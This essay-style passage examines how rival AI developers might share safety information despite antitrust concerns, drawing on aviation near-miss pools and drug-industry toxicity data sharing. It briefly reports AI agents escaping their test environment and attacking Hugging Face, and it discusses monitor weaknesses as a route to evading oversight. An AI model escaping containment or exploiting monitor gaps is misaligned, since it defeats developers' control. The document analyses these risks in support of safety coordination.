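In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he cited airlines as a precedent. His view has some support, since the developers tested each other's models and set up the Forum's channel without a special law, and the Forum says its procedures comply with antitrust rules.

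Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter companies from working together, even when they would probably win. If sharing a set of test results is worth $2 million to a developer, and there is a 1% chance that it leads to a lawsuit costing $500 million, the expected cost is $5 million and the developer keeps the results to itself. Nobody outside the company would hear about that decision, so the exchanges that take place are a biased sample of those that developers consider.

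The legal position has also become less clear. Until 2024, the two US antitrust agencies had joint guidelines that recognised the benefits of some collaboration between competitors. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked regulators that year to explain what safety coordination the law allows. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), of which OpenAI is a member, called in May for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information. The Forum's call doesn't flatly contradict Lehane, because a company may also want protection from other kinds of lawsuit or from leaks of what it shared.

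Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption. According to Claims Journal, it would let developers share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. A person familiar with the bill said in September that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Lehane is probably right that developers can already exchange jailbreaks and most test methods, and the bill would mainly reassure their lawyers. Neither current law nor an exemption for sharing information would clearly protect an agreement to delay. The September lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of an illegal agreement gives companies a reason to be careful, whether or not it succeeds. Governments that want developers to pause together will probably have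 to order it or pass a law that allows it.

### Surveys on sharing

There is little survey evidence on how much developers' staff want to share. The best-known survey, from spring 2023, is now mostly of historical interest. Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what developers of artificial general intelligence should do, and 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 listed practices, including sharing information about security incidents with other developers and notifying them before deploying a powerful model.

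The answers show that sharing sounded reasonable to a small group of experts, many of whom already worked on AI risks. They did not have to choose between sharing and keeping a lead, and they answered before the Forum existed and before AI agents had attacked anyone. A more useful survey would ask staff about particular cases, such as whether they would send a rival a jailbreak that also works on their own model, or the score that led them to delay a release. The employees' petition of 2026 is more recent, but it was about slowing AI down, and a petition can't show how many people refused to sign.

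### What gets through and who is left out

| Arrangement | Capability information that rivals receive | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-tests of 2025 | Little, because the models were already on sale | All other developers, until publication |
| Forum agreement | Dangerous capabilities, by design | Non-members, including xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek as of November 2025 |
| Proposed standards body | Depends on whether it runs tests and who sees the scores | Probably Meta and many open-model developers at first |
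| Paris Call | Capabilities and comparable test findings, published for everyone | Google, Meta and all Chinese developers |

The companies shared the least capability information in the cross-tests, mainly because they chose released models. They could not have used the same approach to warn each other about a model still in training, when a warning would help most.

An incident alert can omit many details about the model involved. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could have told rivals how its agents got out of their test environment and which logs would show a similar escape. Rivals could have used that information to check their own systems without knowing the model's benchmark scores, size or release date. The alert would still have revealed that the model was capable of the attack, but what happened to Hugging Face made that public anyway.

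Sharing capability information privately might also support restraint. Anthropic's safety policy commits it to delay in some circumstances if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, and rivals could supply that evidence in confidence. But the Forum's members agreed to share information for managing threats to security and public safety. If they began using that information to decide how fast to develop their models, the exchange would become less like the first antitrust example and more like the fourth.

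The developers outside these arrangements may need the information most. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index, and none belonged to the Forum in November 2025. A jailbreak that the members have fixed may still work on an outsider's model, and a criminal needs only one model that works. There are reasons to withhold the more sensitive material from some outsiders. The Banks–Schiff bill, for example, treats Chinese companies as a source of the threat, and members can hardly share warnings about those companies with them.

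The Forum plans to try sharing safety information with frontier developers that are not members. It could start with information about jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities. It could keep reports on dangerous capabilities within a smaller group, or send them through an intermediary that removes details competitors don't need, much as airlines and drug makers have done with their own safety data.

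## Aviation: rivals that pool safety reports

American airlines compete for the same passengers, but since 2007 they have sent records of their errors and near misses to a trusted third party that passes on only what its members have agreed to share.

### One hazard, from a flight recorder to other airlines

An aircraft is on an unstable approach if it comes in to land too fast or off course, or needs large corrections close to the ground. Under the Flight Safety Foundation criteria quoted in *Stabilised Approach*, the approach should be stable by 1,000 feet above the airport when flying on instruments, and by 500 feet in clear weather. Kaya, St-Laurent and colleagues cite industry figures showing that 61% of accidents from 2012 to 2016 happened during approach and landing. Of those, 16% involved an unstable approach, which is about one in ten of all accidents.

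US Airways collected recorder data from many flights, so it could see a pattern in bad approaches that individual pilots might have blamed on the wind or a lapse in concentration. Aviation Week's *Problem Procedures Finder* reports that the airline's aircraft had more unstable approaches when they used one procedure for runway 23 at Charlotte. The airline used the data to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that the procedure was a primary factor.

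Airlines can tell each other about such problems at InfoShare, a closed meeting. Flight Ops InfoShare's *Flight Ops Information Sharing Meeting Summary* (2009) records presentations by 11 airlines, including US Airways, United, American and Delta. One airline had found which approach to an airport led to fewer unstable landings and told its pilots to request it. The presentations also showed that the emphasis on saving fuel led pilots to misjudge how quickly they could slow down.

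Warnings can also reach pilots whose employers were not at the meeting. Shortly before the 2024 Super Bowl in Las Vegas, a business-jet operator told MITRE, the nonprofit that holds the pooled data, that its pilots kept getting "pull up" alerts near Henderson airport. McCollum writes in *Touchdown* that analysts found within a couple of days that a significant proportion of flights to Henderson got similar alerts. MITRE and the FAA then published a fact sheet for pilots flying in for the game.

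A later warning concerned circling approaches, in which a pilot flies towards one runway and then turns to land on another. NBAA (2026), the business-aviation association, reports that the pooled data linked circling approaches to unstable approaches. It lists airports where circling approaches are common but does not identify the operators that fly them badly.

### Who reports, and what protects them

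Much of the data comes through three channels:

| Channel | What it collects | Main protection | Who can use the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others | NASA removes identities, and the FAA waives penalties for many accidental violations | Anyone |
| Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) | Reports from employees of airlines and repair stations | Nobody can discipline an employee on the basis of an accepted report | The employer and the data pool |
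| Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) | Data from flight recorders | Pilots and airlines stay anonymous in what the FAA receives | The airline and the data pool |

The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* traces it to the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which found that aviation organisations were not sharing information. NASA runs the system so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the FAA, which can punish them. Specialists first check the reports for urgent hazards, then combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details and add the result to a public database. By 2008, ASRS was receiving more than 50,000 reports a year.

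The law firm Shackelford explains that the immunity covers only the penalty, so the FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule. To qualify, the pilot must have filed a report in time, and the violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime or an accident. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude and doesn't know whether anyone noticed can therefore file a free report to protect against a penalty.

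ASAP also protects employees from their employer. A committee of management, union and regulatory representatives decides whether to accept each report, and rejects those that appear to involve gross negligence, crime, substance abuse or deliberate falsification.

### What the intermediary does

The data pool is called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Each member still owns its data, and other members cannot see it directly. MITRE removes identities, combines recorder data with radar tracks and written reports, and looks for hazards. It also calculates benchmarks, so an airline with unstable approaches on 4% of its landings might learn that the average is 2.5%, but not which competitors are below it.

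The airlines at InfoShare present under their own names and must agree not to use one another's information for "commercial, competitive, punitive, or litigation purposes". An airline can still advertise its own safety record, but it can't use what a competitor disclosed at the meeting to attack that competitor. CANSO (2024), an association of air traffic control providers, has almost the same rule for its members.

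Seven airlines joined when ASIAS started in October 2007. ASIAS now lists 45 commercial airlines, 161 business and other operators, and four manufacturers. McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* reports that by about 2022 the member airlines accounted for more than 99% of US airline operations. The pool contains recorder data from over 32 million flights and radar data from over 120 million.

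The FAA strengthened the legal protection in October 2026, when it finalised an order that generally exempts information from freedom-of-information requests if it was volunteered through the US Aviation Safety Team, which now includes ASIAS (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The order doesn't cover crimes, reckless conduct or intentional falsification.

### How much safer did sharing make flying?

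Supporters most often cite a figure from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a government and industry group founded in 1997. CAST set out to cut fatal airline accidents in the United States by 80%. According to ASIAS, CAST reported in 2007 that the fatal accident rate had fallen by 83%. Flight Safety Foundation instead describes an 83% fall in fatality risk from 1998 to 2008. CAST's next goal was to halve the accident rate by 2025.

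ASIAS can't have caused much of the 83% fall, because it started only at the end of that period. CAST had relied on detailed studies of what caused accidents, followed by safety measures that airlines adopted voluntarily. Competitors were still cooperating, but their cooperation did not depend on a central pool of confidential near-miss reports.

CAST wasn't the only cause of the decline in accidents either. It began just after two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, so the accident rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Airlines were also replacing older aircraft. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes the long decline in accidents to regulation, safety culture, training and technology, and notes that the newest generation of aircraft has the lowest accident rate. Airbus has a commercial interest in crediting new aircraft, but the other causes it lists are plausible too.

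The recent improvement is not confined to the United States either. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives a worldwide average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, compared with one per 3.5 million a decade earlier. The rate fell by more than a third, and most of the world's airlines do not belong to ASIAS. The effect of ASIAS within the United States is hard to isolate because almost no large airline stayed out.

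Individual fixes are better evidence. ASIAS reports more than 150 studies, which led to 24 CAST safety measures. In 2014, CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on pooled data, without waiting for an accident or incident. In Denver, analysis of the data contributed to a new approach path that keeps aircraft landing on parallel runways further apart. These cases show that sharing data leads airlines and regulators to act, but they don't show how many crashes it has prevented.

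### Why airlines take part

An airline gains little by keeping a hazard secret. If it knows a procedure at Charlotte is dangerous and says nothing, a competitor may crash there, and some passengers may switch airlines. But others may stop flying, and the FAA may impose costly new rules on everyone. An airline that shares its warnings also benefits from those its competitors send in return.

The FAA sets minimum safety standards for all airlines, so no airline has to rely on a competitor's goodwill. The FAA can also punish pilots, so they value immunity.

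The data have little commercial value. Schedules are already public, and competitors cannot infer fares from a rate of unstable approaches. But a competitor could learn something about an airline's efforts to cut costs from some of the data, such as the comments about fuel saving.

These reasons have little to do with the trust argument. An airline that reads an ASIAS benchmark doesn't learn whether any particular competitor is careful. Aviation is mainly evidence that rivals will share information about hazards and safety results when they have other reasons to.

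### A collision the data could have predicted

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner operated by PSA Airlines collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. After the accident, ASIAS analysts found 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other.

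Before the accident, neither ASIAS nor the FAA had identified the airport as unusually risky. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) explains that their analyses combined all traffic without examining helicopters separately. The airport looked safer than average on one such overall measure, because collision-avoidance systems issued climb or descend instructions 13.9 times per 10,000 flights there, compared with 21.7 nationally. PSA belonged to ASIAS but had no access to the data on how close aircraft came to each other, and the Army was not a member.

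Confidentiality also limits outside scrutiny. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB can ask ASIAS only for information about specific US airline accidents. The ASIAS board, which includes airlines, unions, manufacturers and government agencies, must approve each request and anything the NTSB publishes from the information it receives. In 2021, government auditors found that the FAA was not giving its own safety inspectors access to national trends from ASIAS, HSToday reported. Airlines might share less without these restrictions, but the restrictions make it harder for anyone else to notice what the analysts have missed.

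### What Boeing did not share about the 737 MAX

The crucial information about the Boeing 737 MAX was never pooled. Boeing developed the aircraft to compete with the Airbus A320neo and wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could repeatedly push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

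Operating data were unlikely to reveal the fault in time. The MAX had been in service for only about 17 months before the first crash, and the software became dangerous only when a sensor failed. If such a failure happened once in 250,000 flights, a pool of 50,000 MAX flights would have only an 18% chance of containing at least one. ASIAS also collects most of its data in the United States, and both crashes happened elsewhere.

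One near miss might have served as a warning. The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem on the same aircraft and landed safely, but their entry in the maintenance log left out important details. Even with a full report, analysts who had never heard of MCAS might not have understood what had happened. According to its published timeline, ASIAS studied uncommanded nose movements on the MAX in 2019, after the Lion Air crash.

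### How AI developers differ from airlines

AI developers are more like Boeing than like airlines. Airlines mostly pool experience from operating aircraft that other companies designed. An AI developer designs the system, often operates it too, and competes on the system's capabilities. A full account of an accident may therefore reveal an unreleased capability or a design weakness, the kind of fact Boeing had a commercial reason to hide.

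Some of aviation's conditions also hold for AI developers. An accident at one developer can hurt the others, as when the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models added to the pressure to regulate the whole industry. Developers also have plenty of near misses to learn from, because their agents carry out huge numbers of tasks and monitors can record what goes wrong. Some hazards, such as jailbreaks, affect several companies' models, much as a badly designed landing approach affects several airlines.

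But an airline doesn't expect one good year to put its competitors out of business permanently, whereas an AI developer might if it believes the AI race will have a single winner. Airlines must also meet the FAA's detailed safety standards, while no equivalent applies to every AI developer, so a careful developer has more reason to worry that a rival is cutting corners.

Anonymity is harder to preserve in a small industry. An airline that knows its own figure and the average of 45 airlines can work out only the average of the other 44. If only two AI developers pooled their figures, each could work out the other's exact figure. Suppose three developers took part, and their models tried to escape their test environments an average of 20 times per company last quarter. A developer whose models made 6 attempts would know that its two rivals averaged 27. An intermediary could publish descriptions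 of hazards instead of averages, but rivals might still recognise whose model was involved. Drug makers face a similar problem with their compounds, and some use technical methods to mask them.

AI developers also move faster, now releasing stronger models every few months, whereas the effort to reduce collision risk at Denver took about a decade. By the time an intermediary had studied a fault in one model, the developer might have replaced that model. AI companies would need something closer to the two-day analysis at Henderson than to a typical long study.

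AI engineers don't need a government licence to work, so a regulator can't encourage them to report mistakes by offering to waive a suspension. They can still lose their jobs, as the three OpenAI researchers did. ASAP offers a protection that a developer could copy without waiting for its rivals or a new law. The company would promise not to discipline anyone on the basis of an accepted safety report, and a committee that included staff and an outsider would decide which reports to accept.

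## Pharmaceuticals: rivals that pool toxicity data

A drug company that tells a rival which molecule damaged rats' livers also reveals what it was working on. The toxicity result is useful to the rival's safety team, especially if it is about to test something similar, but the molecule's structure may also show the rival's chemists which biological target the company is pursuing. Companies have not yet patented most of the compounds in their early research, so they treat the structures as trade secrets. Airlines can pool reports of bad landings through an intermediary without revealing anything comparable.

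*Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber et al., 2014) gives an example of a safety team using other companies' data. Two drug candidates had lowered red blood cell counts in rats. Both contained a benzoic acid group, and chemists wondered whether removing it would solve the problem. The team searched a database of 1,214 compounds from 13 companies and found that 18% of the compounds with that group had affected the blood, compared with 26% of all compounds. This was weak evidence against the group being the cause, since at most about 13 compounds contained it.

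A search for the same pattern of blood changes was more helpful. It found 20 compounds, two of which resembled the candidates and acted on a related target. The changes had also appeared in dogs. The team concluded that the harm probably came from acting on the target, so a small change to the molecule was unlikely to help. The team needed no new animal tests, but it had to see the structures and targets of other compounds, the information companies most want to hide.

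### Hiding the molecule

The database came from eTOX, a €18.7 million project that began in 2010. The 13 participating drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, Novartis and Pfizer, extracted results from old animal studies, most of them archived on paper or as scans. Lhasa Limited, a nonprofit, held the data as a trusted intermediary.

*The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* (Cases, Briggs and colleagues, 2014) describes four levels of secrecy. A company could make a study public, share it in full with the other members, share the toxicity results without the structure and pharmacological details, or keep the study to itself and use it only to check the project's prediction models. In August 2014, the companies were hiding the structures of 515 of the 1,403 substances, or 37%. By the end of the project, eTOX had collected 8,196 studies of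 1,947 compounds.

Some analyses don't need the compounds' chemical structures. Briggs and colleagues checked how well standard blood tests predict effects on the liver. The best single test, for the enzyme ALT, flagged only 40% of the compounds that affected liver tissue. Counting a change in either ALT or a second enzyme, ALP, raised this to 48%, with slightly fewer false alarms. This finding is useful to every company, but it doesn't measure how many harmful drugs the project stopped.

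The successor project, eTRANSAFE, collected more than 10,000 studies from thirteen companies, according to GRIB's *Culmination of the eTRANSAFE project to share data*. At the project's midpoint, however, companies had classed 91% of their donated data as off limits to other members, mainly for legal reasons, according to *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* (Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues, 2021).

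The project therefore explored "partial sharing". Members would see the whole animal study but not the compound's name, structure, target or intended use, or the company it came from. They could still:

- combine the untreated control animals from many studies, to learn what is normal and perhaps use fewer control animals in future
- compare how often a toxic effect appears in different species
- ask the owner, in confidence, for more information about a rare effect.

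According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, most of the participating companies now use eTRANSAFE's tools in their research and development. This suggests they find the tools useful, but it doesn't show how much safer their drugs are.

BioCelerate, an industry consortium whose members exchange toxicology data, has worked on a more basic obstacle, inconsistent data. Since 2018 it has led efforts with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, to analyse results across studies. The FDA holds more than 10,000 sets of animal data in a standard format, but *sendigR*, a paper on software for this work, explains that companies apply the standard inconsistently. The eTOX team found that wording varied too, with 18,808 synonyms for the 848 standard terms on its list for tissue damage. These inconsistencies make pooling laborious. This work does not show how much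 BioCelerate's members have gained from their exchange.

### Training a shared model on private data

In a three-year project called MELLODDY, ten companies trained a shared model without handing over their data. The model predicts how a molecule behaves in laboratory tests, including toxicity tests. *MELLODDY* (2022), the paper on the results, reports that the data included more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules.

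The method is called federated learning. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, describe how it worked:

1. Each company turned its molecules into "fingerprints", lists of numbers that record which chemical fragments a molecule contains. It removed the original structures and the names and targets of its tests, and kept the fingerprints in its own cloud account.
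2. All the companies used the same "trunk", the shared part of a neural network. Each added a private "head" that predicted the results of its own tests.
3. Each company ran the model on some of its data and calculated how the numbers in the trunk should change to improve the predictions.
4. It disguised these changes with random numbers and sent them to a central server.
5. The server added up the changes and returned the total. Every company updated its trunk, and the process started again.

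The disguise works because the random numbers cancel out. Suppose companies A, B and C want to change one number in the trunk by 2, −1 and 5. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one company adds to its change and the other subtracts from its own. If the secret numbers are 10 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 7 for B and C, the server receives 16, −4 and −6. It cannot recover any company's change from these, but they add up to 6, the correct total. The MELLODDY companies also added a mask that only they could remove, so the server didn't learn the total either.

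Without the disguise, an attacker who saw one company's changes and already had a molecule in mind could tell with over 90% accuracy whether the company had trained on it. With the disguise, a member can still run this test on the combined changes and may learn that one of its partners has the molecule, but not which one. If a company leaves and the test no longer detects the molecule, the others can guess that the company had it. Oldenhof and colleagues therefore suggest letting companies join or leave only in groups. Their analysis assumes that members follow the protocol, even if they are curious about each other's data.

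A trained model can also leak information about its training data. In *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy*, Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the molecules that models were trained on, using only the models' outputs. In a typical case, they correctly identified 23 of 859 training molecules with no false positives, when chance would have given 2. All but two of the 23 belonged to the rarer class of results, which often contains the most valuable molecules. Combining two kinds of attack raised the total to 53. Models trained on more molecules leaked a smaller share of them.

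All ten MELLODDY companies got better models, but the gains were small. The shared model typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one when sorting molecules into active and inactive, and 2% when estimating the strength of an effect. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, puts the companies' original sorting scores at 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, so a model that scored 0.70 would have risen to about 0.71.

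The models could also make confident predictions about more kinds of molecule. Oldenhof and colleagues give a typical increase of 10%, while *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by someone the project's leader once supervised, gives a median of 5.5%, possibly because it measures the increase differently. Most of the new predictions were that a molecule would be inactive. Improvements were markedly larger for standard safety tests and tests of how the body absorbs and processes a drug. Computing for the final year cost about $1.2 million, little compared with the cost of a clinical trial, so even a small gain could be worthwhile.

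MELLODDY did not separate safety from performance, because the same trunk also helps companies find drugs that work. But every member received the trunk, so no company had to give a rival an advantage it did not get itself. The disguise makes it harder to tell who contributed most, which could matter if companies had to divide profits from the model.

Companies are still trying the approach. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (April 2026) describes a five-company pilot for biologic drugs such as antibodies. However, BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) points out that the method can't make up for data that are scarce across the industry, such as results from patients.

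### When a rival's drug fails

Companies usually announce when they abandon a drug in clinical trials. Most of these drugs were unsafe or did not work, so the announcement is a warning to anyone developing something similar. Rivals also learn that they have one fewer competitor. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) examined which effect matters more.

The study followed 10,639 projects, each a drug aimed at a particular disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger compared projects in the six months after a rival's failure with others of the same age, for the same disease, that had not recently had a rival fail.

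| What the failed rival drug had in common with the company's own | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease and same biological mechanism | Up 109% |
| Same mechanism, different disease | Up 17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No detectable change |

Companies dropped an average of 1.2% of projects per quarter, so a rise of 109% would take this to about 2.5%. Most projects continued even after the most relevant bad news. When few drugs were competing to treat a disease, companies were more likely to continue after a rival drug with a different mechanism failed. Companies with projects in phase III, where they already had much more data of their own, did not react to failures in phase II.

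In 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics stopped a trial of a drug with the same mechanism, citing that failure. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another such drug, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

Similar drugs might also fail independently at about the same time. Krieger found much the same pattern among projects too young to have finished a typical phase II trial, which makes this explanation less likely. But the study combines failures over safety with failures over efficacy, so it cannot show how rivals respond to safety news alone.

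The leading AI developers build similar systems for many of the same customers, so they resemble drug companies that target the same disease through the same mechanism. If they reacted as those companies do, news of a competitor's serious failure would make them more careful, even though it also showed that the competitor was in trouble. But a drug company that ignores such a warning will probably lose money, because regulators are unlikely to approve a drug with the same fault. An AI developer may still be able to sell a model that shares its competitor's fault.

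Companies may also slow down because they expect to learn from rivals' trials. In 2017, the FDA strengthened its rules on publishing trial results. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that the share of unsuccessful phase II trials that companies reported rose from 60% to 75%, while the share of successful ones rose from 85% to 92%.

The median phase II trial also lengthened from about 700 days to about 900. Rising costs could explain some of this. But after 2017, companies were less likely to start a trial when many related trials had finished but had not yet reported results, which suggests they were waiting to learn from rivals. The model of AI releases by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci predicts the same behaviour. The delay makes patients wait longer for new drugs. In an AI race, it might give developers more time for safety work, but only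 if another developer was willing to go first.

### Abandoned compounds and live ones

Companies share data on old compounds more readily than on those they are still developing. Pognan and colleagues expect data to become less sensitive with time, so they want companies to deposit secret studies now and unlock them later. But a failed compound can stay sensitive for years if the company is still working on related ones. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review from October 2026, reports that companies are often unwilling to share data even on their failures.

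Pooled databases therefore probably contain too many old compounds. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* explains that predictions are reliable only for molecules like those in the training data. So the databases may help least with the newest kinds of drug. MELLODDY could include current research because the data never left their owners' control. But its members got only predictions, and could not look up similar compounds the way the team investigating the blood changes did.

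AI developers have both kinds of data:

| AI data | Closer to an abandoned or a live compound? | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The cause of an old incident, after the developer has fixed it | Abandoned | A hazard to check for, but little about current models |
| Safety tests of a retired model | Mostly abandoned | Weaknesses that may remain in its successors |
| Weaknesses in monitors still in use | Live | How the developer oversees its models, and how to evade that oversight |
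| Dangerous-capability scores for an unreleased model | Live | How far ahead the developer is |

AI data should lose their sensitivity faster than drug data, because developers replace their models within months. But the data may become less useful just as quickly. A developer could follow eTRANSAFE's example by giving an intermediary the full record of an incident immediately and setting a fixed date for sharing it with rivals. Until then, the intermediary could warn rivals about the hazard without naming the model.

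As a counterpart to eTRANSAFE's data on control animals, developers could publish their monitors' false-alarm rates on routine, harmless tasks even sooner. Rivals could use those rates to judge their own monitors without learning what an unreleased model can do.

Developers could also use federated learning to train a shared detector for agents that try to escape their test environments, with each company keeping its own logs. They would need a common way to describe what agents do, just as the drug companies needed common molecular fingerprints. If a MELLODDY member detected a partner's molecule, any of nine companies could have owned it, but in a group of three AI developers, a detected log could have come from only two.
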